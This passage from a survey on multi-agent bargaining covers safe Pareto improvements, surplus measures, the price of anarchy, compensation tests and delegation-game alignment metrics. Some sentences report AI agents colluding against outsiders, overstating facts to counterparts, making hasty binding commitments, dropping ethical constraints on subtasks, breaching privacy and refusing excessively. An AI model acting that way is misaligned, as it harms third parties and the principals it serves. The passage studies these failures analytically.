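Sometimes one principal can make an improvement alone. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource. The first robot is tempted to take too much, so the second guards the resource, and the principals get 1 and 2. If the first principal commits its robot to restraint, the second robot has no reason to stand guard, and both principals get 4. A principal with this power could instead make a commitment that benefits only itself, but they argue that this is risky because the other side may retaliate. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other can reject the offer and leave both with nothing.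 Standard theory predicts that the responder will accept even a tiny offer, but in experiments people often settle on an equal split.

### Making the idea easier to apply

A principal that would benefit from a safe Pareto improvement might still hesitate to take part. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) examines when a principal would choose to participate. In the paper, agents are computer programs that can read each other's source code, and principals have beliefs about which programs the others will submit.

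In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and no meeting is worth nothing to either. If each assistant insists on its principal's favourite slot, the meeting does not happen. A program that can renegotiate starts by working out what both programs' default strategies would lead to. If the result is inefficient and the two programs propose the same improvement, they switch to it. Otherwise each follows its default. Here, the programs could switch from no meeting to slot 3.

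DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each principal will choose a program that renegotiates if it is certain that the others won't punish it for doing so, and if it prefers renegotiating when its expected payoff is the same either way. Under similar assumptions, they show that principals can secure at least the lowest payoff they would get in any efficient outcome, which is 1 each in the meeting example. That floor can be very low. In the supply contract, it is −10 for the seller.

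Real agents may not be able to inspect one another's code or goals. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore studies commitments that others can check afterwards from the players' actions. In the simplest kind, the players promise not to take certain actions. In another, they reveal how they would have played by default and commit to a better outcome for each case. A third kind uses a *token game*, in which the players announce moves that have no direct effect but determine what they must then do.

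In the paper's example of a token game, two countries dispute part of a seaway. If both claim the disputed part by announcement, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, each gets −10. In the token game, the countries instead write "navy" or "announcement" on pieces of paper and reveal them together. They have already agreed on a lottery over real actions for each combination, and these actions include some claims to the whole seaway that neither would make by default. The lotteries are meant to turn every payoff *v* into 0.6*v* + 2. If both write "announcement", each then gets 3.2. If only one writes "navy", it gets 5 and the other gets 2. If both write "navy", each should get −4 by this formula, though the paper's table has −5.5, which is still better than −10.

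The token game has the same structure as the original, so the countries can play it themselves and keep their own goals. Nobody has to verify that an agent sincerely regards a harmless outcome as a war, but the countries must be able to check that both sides ran the lottery and acted on its result.

The same reasoning can guide someone who sets the rules for others. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, imagine a person choosing which of several games Alice and Bob will play. Suppose play in the first game corresponds to play in a second, which lacks one of the first game's dominated options, and play in the second corresponds to play in a third, which has higher payoffs throughout. The person can then infer that the third game is better than the first for both players. Deriving all the consequences of arbitrary assumptions of this kind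 is computationally hard in general, but under assumptions like these two, repeatedly applying a few simple rules finds every such improvement.

### How often safe improvements exist

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 study adds money to token games. Players can commit to paying each other, to destroying some of their own payoff ("money burning"), or to trading with an outsider. Money burning can help keep the new game isomorphic to the old one when an available outcome would give a player too high a payoff.

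The trade with an outsider is the reverse of insurance, since the players receive money up front and pay out if things go badly. Take a game of Chicken in which both players lose 9 if both dare, and every other outcome gives them a total of 6. The players commit to carrying out an outcome worth 6 in total, whatever happens. They then play a token version of Chicken and use payments to give each player what the same moves would have earned in the original game. If both dare in the token game, their payoffs total −18 while the actual outcome yields 6, which leaves a surplus of 24. They sell the right to this surplus in advance. If each player dares with probability 1/6, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, that right is worth 24 × 1/36, or about 0.67, to the buyer. If they sell it for that much and split the money, their expected total rises from about 5.33 to 6.

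This scheme works in nearly every game whose total payoff can vary, provided that someone who cannot influence how the game goes will pay for the right. It also requires payoffs that people can transfer as easily as money.

To compare the other methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. For each method, they recorded whether a safe Pareto improvement existed and how much the best one raised the players' total payoff. Token games with payments or money burning did substantially better on both measures than plain token games or Oesterheld and Conitzer's original method of changing the agents' goals. Payments helped most when combined with token games.

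The results also depend on which options agents can be trusted to avoid. If agents also rule out options that are worse than some random mix of others, the share of games with an improvement rises by 11.3% to 53.4% in relative terms, depending on the method. The experiment used random payoffs, which look little like those of a supply contract or a territorial dispute, so it is better evidence about which methods are more powerful than about how often real agents could use them.

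### Objections and replies

Removing the cost of conflict may encourage agents to risk it. If Aliceland knows that a double demand is now harmless, it may instruct its agent to demand the desert more often, and Bobbesia may therefore refuse to take part. As a remedy, the Center on Long-Term Risk proposes *participation independence*, which means that an agent should make the same demands whether or not its counterpart joins the scheme. It also considers a stricter condition, that the agent should make the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that its counterpart would not join. An agent that demands 60% whether or not its counterpart joins, but would have demanded only 50% with that knowledge, meets the first condition but not the stricter one. Researchers have not settled whether the stricter condition is necessary.

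The parties may also favour different safe improvements, which brings back the bargaining problem they were trying to avoid. The payoff floor that DiGiovanni and colleagues found partly solves this, because principals can reach it without first agreeing on a particular improvement. In the random games, payments tended to make agreement harder because they let players shift gains from one to another.

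A deeper objection, which the Center on Long-Term Risk attributes to Oesterheld, questions why a principal should compare the new instructions with the default of telling the agents to play the original game as well as they can. The new instructions are guaranteed to beat that default, but they may not beat other instructions, such as one to demand the desert no matter what. Renegotiation may answer this objection, because principals can add it to whatever program they would otherwise have used.

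Trust is a practical obstacle to all of these schemes. A country that gives up its army must be confident that the other will too. Commitments that observers can verify afterwards reduce the need to look inside an agent, but someone must still enforce them, perhaps through courts or the threat of a damaged reputation. Being able to make commitments can also cause conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that each bind a successor to demanding 60% of a resource before either can see what the other has done. It plans to test whether models endorse hasty commitments like these, which could also rule out a safe improvement later.

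Finally, a safe Pareto improvement can leave an unequal division as it was. The Center on Long-Term Risk sees this as an advantage, because the parties do not have to agree on what is fair and neither gives up bargaining power by taking part. But the gains can also be one-sided. In one of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's versions of Chicken, every safe improvement based on an isomorphic token game with payments benefits only the first player. And if default play in the supply contract leads to Losing, a safe improvement must give the buyer at least 130. Losing is the only outcome that does, so the seller still loses 10.

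## Surplus: how much value is created and who captures it

Pareto efficiency and individual rationality are pass-or-fail tests. No deal and Stalled get the same results on both, although Stalled gives each principal 20 more, and surplus measures this difference.

### Total surplus and surplus share

The *total surplus* of an outcome *x* is the sum of the parties' gains over their baselines, *S*(*x*) = Σ(*uᵢ*(*x*) − *dᵢ*). *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) evaluates bargaining models on the sale of a single item. If the item is worth *b* to the buyer and *s* to the seller, and they trade at price *p*, the buyer gains *b* − *p* and the seller gains *p* − *s*. The price cancels, so the total surplus is *b* − *s*. For example, selling a car worth $14,000 to the buyer and $12,000 to the seller yields a surplus of $2,000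 at any price.

The price determines each side's *surplus share*, which is (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*) for the buyer and (*p* − *s*)/(*b* − *s*) for the seller. At a price of $13,500, the seller captures 75% of the surplus.

In a contract with several terms, the total surplus can vary too. *From Chats to Markets* (2026), a benchmark paper on negotiating agents, notes that price only redistributes surplus, whereas other terms can create it if the two sides value them differently. If faster delivery is worth 30 to the buyer and costs the seller 10, agreeing to it adds 20. The *fraction of surplus realised* is the total the agents reach divided by the best feasible total (120 in the supply contract).

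| Outcome (A, B, C) | Total surplus | Fraction realised | Shares of A, B, C | Total if C is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |
| Stalled (20, 20, 0) | 40 | 33% | 50%, 50%, 0% | 40 |
| Balanced (50, 50, 0) | 100 | 83% | 50%, 50%, 0% | 100 |
| Lopsided (95, 15, 0) | 110 | 92% | 86%, 14%, 0% | 110 |
| Losing (130, −10, 0) | 120 | 100% | 108%, −8%, 0% | 120 |
| Collusive (70, 70, −60) | 80 | 67% | 87.5%, 87.5%, −75% | 140 |

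Dominance ranked only four of the 15 pairs of outcomes, but total surplus ranks them all. It puts Losing first, even though the seller takes a loss. If C is left out, Collusive comes first instead. A developer who rewarded agents for total surplus alone would train them to reach one of these two outcomes.

The same thing can happen with a single item. If the buyer's agent talks the seller's agent into selling the car for $11,000, the buyer gains $3,000 and the seller loses $1,000, but the total is still $2,000. The problem is visible in the shares, because one party can capture more than 100% only if another loses. For such cases, Bergemann and colleagues set a party's payoff at minus infinity if it breaches its own price limit. They also report breaches separately and calculate surplus shares only for deals within both limits.

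### The size of a loss

A Pareto test treats small and large failures alike. If both sides prefer to settle early, a contract signed in the first round dominates the same contract signed in the third or the thirtieth. Both later contracts fail the test, but the one signed in the thirtieth round wastes far more surplus.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) measured this kind of waste in 9,840 supply-chain negotiations between language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and, before accounting for delay, realised 95.4% of the best possible surplus. But they took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. The delay wasted 21–34% of the best possible surplus, depending on how patient the parties were, and most of that loss would not show in the agreement rate alone.

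Total surplus also ranks the outcomes correctly when the agents should not trade, as in about 35% of Bergemann and colleagues' scenarios, because any sale would produce negative surplus and no deal produces zero.

Even ideal agents may be unable to realise all of the surplus. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite about buyers and sellers who each know only their own value for an item. In general, without an outside subsidy, no trading rule can bring about every worthwhile sale while giving both sides a reason to take part and report their values honestly. Some missing surplus may therefore result from private information rather than bad bargaining.

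### The price of anarchy

Surplus can also measure how well a set of rules works when every agent pursues its own interest. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. The *price of anarchy* compares the worst such equilibrium with the best feasible outcome. For payoffs, *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the best achievable total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. A value of 1 means that self-interest does not reduce the total, even in the worst equilibrium.

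In the farmers' game, Anil and Bala get a total of 6 if both use pest control. The only equilibrium is for both to use Toxic Tide, which gives them a total of 4. The price of anarchy is 6/4 = 1.5.

*Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009) analyses two senders who each have one unit of traffic and choose between two identical network links. The outcome is measured by the load on the busier link, so the best result is 1, with one sender on each link. But it is also an equilibrium for each sender to choose by tossing a coin. They then pick the same link half the time, so the expected load on the busier link is 1.5. Because a lower load is better, the ratio here is the worst equilibrium divided by the best result, which is again 1.5.

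The price of anarchy does not distinguish the farmers' failure, which is conflict, from the senders', which is miscoordination. It also measures only the worst equilibrium, and the senders have better ones in which each uses a different link. When there are as many senders as links and both numbers grow, the price of anarchy rises slowly but without limit.

*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to markets in which AI agents bid to answer a user's prompt. The highest bidder wins and pays its bid, so each agent has a reason to bid less than the job is worth to it. Suppose the job is worth 10 to one agent, which bids 6, and 8 to another, which bids 7. The second agent wins, and 2 units of value are lost.

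Trivedi and colleagues invert the ratio, so 100% is ideal. Earlier theory guarantees only about 63%, but they prove that competition raises this guarantee. It rises to about 82% if at least two bidders always value the job at no less than half the expected top value.

They then simulated such a market, using data on how well 110 models answered more than 30,000 prompts. Total value reached 99.2% of the maximum in a typical equilibrium. In an equilibrium they selected to be bad for welfare, it was 98.8% overall and 93% for the worst-affected group of prompts. The loss was 5.1% in a small market with one strong model and three weaker ones, and 0.8% in a comparable market with two strong models.

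These numbers are encouraging for a market designer, but they come from bids calculated by a solver and do not show how language models would bid on their own. They also count only gains to the bidders and the platform. Trivedi and colleagues assume that users pay exactly what an answer is worth to them, which sets every user's gain to zero, and they leave out effects on outsiders. A market could therefore score 99% even if the platform kept nearly all the surplus or the answers harmed outsiders.

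### Compensation that nobody has to pay

Total surplus favours Losing because it lets a large gain outweigh a smaller loss. In the 1930s, economists argued over whether they could justify such trade-offs. As HET Website's *The Paretian System* recounts, Lionel Robbins held that economists had no scientific way to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. Roy Harrod replied that they could then recommend almost nothing, not even the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws, since repeal made bread cheaper but hurt landowners.

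In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each proposed a way to judge changes that help some people and hurt others. Under the *Kaldor–Hicks test*, a change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Feldman stresses in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* that this compensation is purely hypothetical.

Moving from Balanced to Losing gives the buyer 80 more and the seller 60 less, so the move passes. If the buyer paid the seller 70, the result would be (60, 60, 0), which is better for both than Balanced. Any payment between 60 and 80 would also leave both better off. The terms of the Losing contract are therefore the most valuable available, and the outcome is bad because the seller gets too little for agreeing to them.

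But the move passes the test whether or not the buyer pays. Moving from No deal to Collusive also passes, because the principals gain 140 and C loses 60. When payoffs can be transferred one for one, as they can here, a move passes exactly when it raises total surplus.

This makes it a weak safety guarantee. Ian Little objected that few people would call a community better off because the rich had gained so much that they "could (but would not) overcompensate the poor". Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, acknowledged that economic progress without compensation had left behind "a roll of victims". He later argued that people who lost from one change would gain from others if society applied the test consistently. Little replied that nothing ensures this. His reply is especially strong for AI agents, since a user whose agent negotiates poorly may lose out in one deal after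 another.

A more modest defence is that the test shows whether the winners could compensate the losers and leaves policymakers to decide whether they should. An evaluator could use it this way to find contracts that would benefit everyone if a transfer were added.

### Making the compensation real

If the winners can afford to compensate the losers, they could offer to. Econlib's *When Is a Change a Good Thing?* points out that a contract all parties entered voluntarily would then show that the change was a real Pareto improvement. The usual explanation for why this doesn't happen is transaction costs, such as the effort of finding everyone affected and agreeing on terms.

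Those costs should be low in the supply contract, because the firms already exchange money and can add 70 to the price. The payment must be part of the deal, since a buyer that has already signed has little reason to pay more. The seller's agent must also know that the seller would lose money on the contract. If the buyer's agent has overstated how much the buyer will order, the seller's agent won't ask for compensation. A marketplace could deal with this by holding a deposit from the buyer until the size of the orders is known.

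The seller's agent could also use its private information to seek a larger payment, by claiming that the move from Balanced costs it 75 instead of 60. If it claimed more than 80, the deal might collapse. Hicks adds that compensation can itself reduce output, for example when it is funded through taxes, and that the calculation should include this loss.

The verdict on Collusive would change if the principals actually had to compensate C. They would pay 60 of their 140, leaving them with 40 each if they shared the cost equally, and both would then prefer Balanced.

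### Scitovsky's reversal

In 1941, Tibor Scitovsky found that the Kaldor–Hicks test can contradict itself when compensation would be in goods. Suppose a laboratory and a game studio are choosing between two hosting packages. Package X has two blocks of processing time and one of storage, and package Y has one of processing time and two of storage. The laboratory values a block of storage at 2 and a block of processing time at 1. The studio's values are the reverse.

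Under X, the laboratory gets the whole package and the studio gets nothing. Under Y, the studio gets the whole package and the laboratory gets nothing. Each package is worth 4 to its recipient. By this test, each package is better than the other. Moving from X to Y passes because the studio could give the laboratory both blocks of storage, worth 4 to the laboratory, and still have processing time worth 2. Moving back also passes because the laboratory could give the studio both blocks of processing time and keep storage worth 2.

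Scitovsky's remedy was to accept a change only if it passes the compensation test and the reverse change fails it. This rules out direct contradictions, but William Gorman showed in 1955 that the rule can still rank one option above a second, and the second above a third, without ranking the first above the third.

The supply contract avoids the problem because its payoffs are all in one unit. Feldman explains that no contradiction arises with a single good, or when relative prices stay the same. One contract between two firms will rarely change market prices, but the combined deals of many agents might. In that case, adding up gains in money would not solve the problem. Economists often measure a person's gain from a change as the most money they could give up afterward and still be as well off as before. When prices shift, the sum of these amounts can be positive for both a change and its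 reversal.

### Comparing payoffs between people

Friedman, in *The Need for Interpersonal Utility in Economics*, argues that Kaldor and Hicks tried to avoid comparing utility between people but failed. If nobody pays the compensation, some people gain and others lose, and calling the result an improvement still requires weighing the gains against the losses.

Adding up agents' payoffs requires weighting them, and preferences alone do not determine the weights. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) note in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* that multiplying someone's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant, leaves the preferences they represent unchanged. But the multiplication can change how outcomes rank by total payoff. Hicks compared adding up payoffs to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles, and he regarded equal weights as one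 arbitrary choice among many.

Money is the most convenient common scale, but it measures willingness to pay, which depends on wealth. For example, two assistants might both try to book a plumber's last appointment of the day. One user has a burst pipe and can afford to offer $100. The other is wealthy, has a dripping tap and offers $300. If the plumber's costs are the same for both jobs, fixing the tap creates $200 more surplus. Most people would still send the plumber to the burst pipe, because an extra dollar usually matters less to a wealthy person. Needs also differ between people with the same income. CORE Econ's *Evaluating institutions and outcomes* gives the example of a seriously ill person who may need much more income than a healthy one to be equally satisfied with life.

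An alternative is to *normalise* the payoffs, for instance by giving each party 0 for its worst outcome and 1 for its best. The table does this for the supply contract. The last column repeats the calculation after adding a seventh option, a contract paying (0, −1,000, 0) that the seller would never knowingly sign.

| Outcome | Original total | Normalised total | Normalised total with the disastrous option added |
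|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 1.13 | 1.93 |
| Stalled | 40 | 1.53 | 2.11 |
| Balanced | 100 | **2.13** | 2.37 |
| Lopsided | 110 | 2.04 | 2.68 |
| Losing | **120** | 2.00 | **2.93** |
| Collusive | 80 | 1.54 | 1.54 |

Normalising ranks Balanced first until someone adds the disastrous option, which stretches the seller's scale. The difference between Balanced and Losing then becomes tiny for the seller, and Losing returns to the top. Whoever writes the list of options can therefore influence the ranking. Normalising also sets the same distance between each person's best and worst outcomes, so a person with a trivial stake counts as much as one who could lose their home.

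Some economists think the profession has become too wary of such comparisons. The economist Little considered them empirical judgements, and thought it common sense that a dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one. Ng (1997) argues that economists' hostility to comparing people's happiness has left them unable to tackle many important problems. Neither argument yields an exact exchange rate between two people's payoffs, but an evaluator may not need one. Losing beats Balanced only if a unit of payoff to the seller counts for less than 4/3 of a unit to the buyer, so a rough idea of whose losses matter more could be enough to reject Losing.

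## Why cooperation among agents can still fail their principals

When agents bargain for their principals, the agents' choices determine how much weight each principal's payoffs get, and those weights may not be the best ones for the principals. Sourbut and colleagues show that this can worsen the outcome even if every agent is loyal and the agents cooperate perfectly.

### Delegation games

In a *delegation game*, each principal is represented by exactly one agent, and only the agents act. The agents' payoffs describe what the agents act to achieve, while the principals' payoffs describe how good each outcome is for the principals.

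In the paper's main example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. A car gets a payoff of 6 for taking the autobahn and 2 for taking the beachfront. If both cars choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. Car 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Cars' payoffs | Car 2: autobahn | Car 2: beachfront |
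|---|---|---|
| **Car 1: autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Car 1: beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

The passengers have somewhat different preferences about speed and comfort.

| Passengers' payoffs | Car 2: autobahn | Car 2: beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1: autobahn** | 2, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **Car 1: beachfront** | 4, 6 | 3, 0 |

A *welfare function* combines all the parties' payoffs into one score, and Sourbut and colleagues use the average. The cars' *maximal welfare*, the best average they can achieve, is 4, which they get by taking different roads. Their *ideal welfare*, the average if each car could have its favourite outcome at once, is 6. They can't reach it because only one of them can have the autobahn to itself. For the passengers, both figures are 5, because they both like it best when Car 1 takes the beachfront and Car 2 takes the autobahn.

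*Welfare regret* is the gap between maximal welfare and the welfare the players actually get. Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so by default both take it. The cars then average 3, a regret of 1, while the passengers average 2.5, a regret of 2.5. Cooperation between the cars might not help the passengers much. If only one car takes the autobahn, the cars average 4 whichever it is, but the passengers average 5 if it is Car 2 and only 3 if it is Car 1.

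### Putting preferences on a common scale

Because rescaling payoffs does not change the preferences they represent, Sourbut and colleagues normalise each player's payoffs before comparing them. They subtract a central value and divide by a measure of size. Let *aᵢ* be agent *i*'s payoffs and *uᵢ* its principal's. The agent's normalised payoffs are

*aᵢ*′ = (*aᵢ* − *cᵢ*)/*mᵢ*, where *mᵢ* = ‖*aᵢ* − *cᵢ*‖.

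Here *cᵢ* is the central value, and ‖·‖ is a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a list of numbers. The same steps turn *uᵢ* into *uᵢ*′, with a scale of *Mᵢ*. In the two-car example, the central value is the midpoint between the highest and lowest payoffs, and the norm is the largest distance from that midpoint. The midpoint is 3 for everyone, and the scale is 1 for Passenger 1 and 3 for everyone else.

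| Car 1's road, Car 2's road | Car 1 | Passenger 1 | Car 2 | Passenger 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn, autobahn | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Autobahn, beachfront | 1 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Beachfront, autobahn | −1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Beachfront, beachfront | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Two players now have the same numbers exactly when they have the same preferences, including preferences between gambles.

The norm used here keeps the arithmetic simple but can exaggerate disagreement. For example, it puts the normalised payoffs (−1, 0, 1) as far from (1, 1, −1) as from their exact opposite, (1, 0, −1). Sourbut and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by using the mean as the central value and Euclidean length as the norm.

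### Four measures

*Individual alignment* measures how similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's:

IA*ᵢ* = 1 − ½‖*uᵢ*′ − *aᵢ*′‖.

An agent's score is 1 minus half the largest gap between its normalised payoffs and its principal's. The score is 1 if their preferences are identical and 0 if they are opposite. The largest gap between Car 1 and its passenger is 4/3, so Car 1 scores 1/3. Car 2's largest gap is 1/3, so it scores 5/6.

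*Individual capability* measures how well an agent pursues its own goals, whether or not its principal shares them. Given what the other agents do, the agent's options range from a worst payoff to a best one. If it gets at least a fraction 1 − *εᵢ* of the way from worst to best, for the smallest such *εᵢ*, then

IC*ᵢ* = 1 − *εᵢ*.

A car that takes the autobahn scores 1, even if its passenger would have preferred the beachfront.

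*Collective alignment* measures how far the agents want the same things. It compares each agent with an imaginary one whose only goal is the group's total payoff:

CA = 1 − Σ*ᵢ* (*mᵢ*/Σ*ⱼmⱼ*)‖*μ* − *aᵢ*′‖, where *μ* = Σ*ᵢ*(*aᵢ* − *cᵢ*)/Σ*ᵢmᵢ*.

The sum is the agents' average distance from the imaginary agent, with more weight on agents whose payoffs vary more. The cars score 1/3 and the passengers score 5/8, so the cars' interests conflict more than their passengers' do.

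Collective alignment also limits how far maximal welfare can fall below ideal welfare. With *n* players, the gap is at most (*K*/*n*)(1 − CA)Σ*ᵢmᵢ*, where *K* is a constant that depends on the norm and equals 1 here. For the cars, this limit is 2, which equals the actual gap between the ideal welfare of 6 and the maximal welfare of 4.

*Collective capability* measures how much of the loss from self-interest the agents manage to avoid. It builds on the price of anarchy. Let *w*⋆ be the agents' maximal welfare, *w*₀ their welfare in the worst Nash equilibrium, and *wₑ* the worst they could do if each also made errors as large as its individual capability allows. Then CC = *δ* if the agents achieve welfare of at least

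*wₑ* + *δ*(*w*⋆ − *w*₀).

If neither car makes errors, *wₑ* and *w*₀ are both 3 and *w*⋆ is 4. The cars score 0 if they both take the autobahn and 1 if they always take different roads. The measure does not depend on whether the cars cooperate through messages, social norms or binding commitments.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that any one of these measures can take any value while the other three stay fixed, so a high score on some of them doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In the farmers' game, for example, the two loyal advisers produce a welfare regret of 1. Sourbut and colleagues also construct a prisoner's dilemma in which the regret is almost as large as the range of payoffs.

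Nearly identical preferences may not help either. In the Traveller's Dilemma, each player can gain a little by undercutting the other, so both end up at the worst of many matching choices. As the number of choices grows, collective alignment approaches 1, yet the welfare regret approaches the full range between the best and worst outcomes. Small errors can also compound. For any error rate above zero, there is a game in which flawless agents achieve ideal welfare but agents with that error rate can end up close to the worst possible result.

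### What perfect agents guarantee

Suppose every agent has perfect individual alignment and capability, and the group has perfect collective capability. The agents then choose the outcome that maximizes their own total payoff. Sourbut and colleagues prove that this outcome is Pareto-efficient for the principals but does not necessarily maximize the principals' total payoff.

Suppose loyal agents, who share their principals' preferences, choose the available outcome with the highest total payoff to the agents. No other available outcome can then be a Pareto improvement for the principals, because switching to it would raise at least one agent's payoff and lower none, making the total higher than the maximum.

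The guarantee extends no further because an agent can have exactly the same preferences as its principal but payoffs on a different scale.

| Outcome | Principals' payoffs | Principals' average | Agents' payoffs | Agents' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10, 0 | 5 | 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| Y | 0, 2 | 1 | 0, 2 | 1 |

Each agent ranks the outcomes as its principal does, so individual alignment is perfect. But the agent whose principal would gain 10 from X counts that gain as only 1, so the agents choose Y, and the principals receive an average of 1 instead of 5. Y is still Pareto-efficient, because switching to X would leave one principal worse off by 2.

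Sourbut and colleagues call this problem miscalibration. Agents are *calibrated* if the ratio *rᵢ* = *Mᵢ*/*mᵢ*, which compares the principal's scale with the agent's, is the same for every principal-agent pair. In the example, the ratios are 10 and 1. Perfect agents that are also calibrated reach the principals' highest total.

A software agent's preferences do not determine a scale for its payoffs, but Sourbut and colleagues argue that agents reveal one through the trade-offs they make. Nearly every Pareto-efficient outcome maximises some weighted total of payoffs, at least when the agents can also choose between gambles. In the supply contract, agents that choose Balanced over Losing reveal that they give the seller's payoffs more weight than the buyer's. Such weights might come from the principals' instructions or from the rates at which the agents can exchange goods, and neither source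 is necessarily fair.

Experiments on real agents have not tested this guarantee. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) notes that none of the studies it cites on harmful group behaviour first established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. Some of the failures may therefore come from misalignment in individual agents.

### A bound on welfare regret

The paper's Theorem 1 limits how badly the principals can do when the agents are not perfect. Let *W* be the principals' average payoff, *W*⋆ its maximum, and *σ* the agents' strategies. Then

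*W*⋆ − *W*(*σ*) ≤ (4*K*/*n*) Σ*ᵢMᵢ*(1 − IA*ᵢ*) + *r*[(*w*₀ − *wₑ*) + (1 − CC)(*w*⋆ − *w*₀)] + *R*(*σ*).

The term that begins with 4*K*/*n* is the loss from misalignment. It is zero if every agent shares its principal's preferences, and a misaligned agent adds more to it when its principal's payoffs vary more.

The term in square brackets is the loss from limited capability. Within it, *w*₀ − *wₑ* is the loss from the agents' individual errors, and (1 − CC)(*w*⋆ − *w*₀) is the loss from their failure to cooperate. The multiplier *r*, which lies between the smallest and largest *rᵢ*, converts the total from the agents' scale to the principals'.

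The remainder, *R*(*σ*), is the cost of miscalibration:

*R*(*σ*) = (1/*n*) Σ*ᵢ*(*rᵢ* − *r*)*mᵢ*[*aᵢ*′(*s*⋆) − *aᵢ*′(*σ*)],

where *s*⋆ is the best outcome for the principals. If all the ratios are equal, setting *r* to their common value makes *R*(*σ*) zero. It can also be made zero if the agents all have identical preferences, because weights do not matter when everyone wants the same thing. In the choice between X and Y, misalignment and limited capability cost nothing, so miscalibration accounts for the whole regret of 4.

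A bound like this can be too loose to be useful. When both cars take the autobahn, misalignment contributes 7/3. The ratios are 1/3 and 1 (the paper's appendix swaps them), and with *r* = 2/3, limited capability and miscalibration contribute 2/3 each. The bound is about 3.67, which is higher than the regret of the passengers' worst outcome, 3.5. The actual regret is 2.5. Theorem 1 is more useful for showing what can go wrong than for certifying that a particular group of agents is safe.

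### Simulations and estimates

Sourbut and colleagues tested the theory on randomly generated games with about ten outcomes each. They raised one measure at a time from 0 to 1 in steps, holding the other three at 0.9, and generated 25 games at each step. The principals' welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, probably because agents can coordinate easily in such small games. Low collective alignment capped the principals' welfare even when the other measures were close to ideal.

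The same pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, but the bounds became looser as the games grew or the fixed measures fell. The researchers also simulated 100,000 games in which they set the ratios directly. When the ratios were uneven, principals could lose welfare even though the agents were aligned and achieved their own best total. All these games had random payoffs, so they illustrate the mathematics but do not show which kind of failure is most common in practice.

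An evaluator has to estimate the measures from limited data. Alignment is easier to estimate than capability, because the evaluator can compare the agents' and principals' payoffs across observed outcomes. Capability depends on what the agents could have achieved instead, which the evaluator may never see.

To get around this, Sourbut and colleagues assume that payoffs are never negative and that the evaluator sees the agents acting both alone and together. The lowest welfare the agents achieve together, divided by the highest, is then an upper limit on their collective capability, and a similar ratio gives an upper limit on each individual's capability. In tests on 100 random games of various sizes, the estimates of alignment were far more accurate than those of capability.

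This method can overrate agents that consistently perform badly. If the two cars took the autobahn every day, the lowest and highest welfare would both be 3, so the ratio would be 1, although the cars' true collective capability is 0. The method assumes that the agents sometimes reach the best outcomes open to them, and an evaluator may not know whether they do.

Loyalty tests such as PrincipalBench do not fully separate the measures either. An agent that reveals its principal's minimum price may give no weight to secrecy, or it may have failed to recognize a trick question. Li and Shi tried two ways of making agents more loyal and found that with both, fewer leaks meant more excessive refusals.

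### When the assumptions fail

Several agents often serve one principal, and each may know only part of what the principal wants. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that agents working on narrow subtasks dropped ethical constraints that applied to the whole project. Small departures from the principal's interests can also build up along a chain of delegation. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) shows that the gap between the last agent's goal and the original principal's welfare is the sum of the gaps added at each step.

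One agent may also serve several principals. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe such an agent as maximising a weighted sum of its users' payoffs, subject to rules about authority and privacy. They tested 26 models on conflicting instructions, access to confidential information and scheduling. Even leading models often failed to keep their priorities stable when users disagreed, and they violated privacy more as conversations went on. The researchers fixed the weights in advance, so the tests measure whether a model follows a given rule, not whether it can find suitable weights.

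Having several agents can sometimes make up for poor alignment. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), a user consults several AI models, none well aligned with her, and then makes the decision herself. Under certain conditions, competition between the models' developers lets her do about as well as she would with a perfectly aligned adviser. Sourbut and colleagues' bound does not cover this case, because their principals leave the decision entirely to their agents.

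Average welfare has the same problems as total surplus when used as the standard. If only the buyer and seller are counted, perfect and calibrated agents choose Collusive or, if a regulator bans it, Losing, and welfare regret is zero either way. Suppose that, under the ban, the seller's agent multiplied its payoffs by 1.5. Balanced would then have the highest total for the agents, at 125, compared with 117.5 for Lopsided and 115 for Losing. The principals' average would fall from 60 to 50, so this result would count as a failure of calibration under the theory, even though the seller would gain 50 instead of losing 10.

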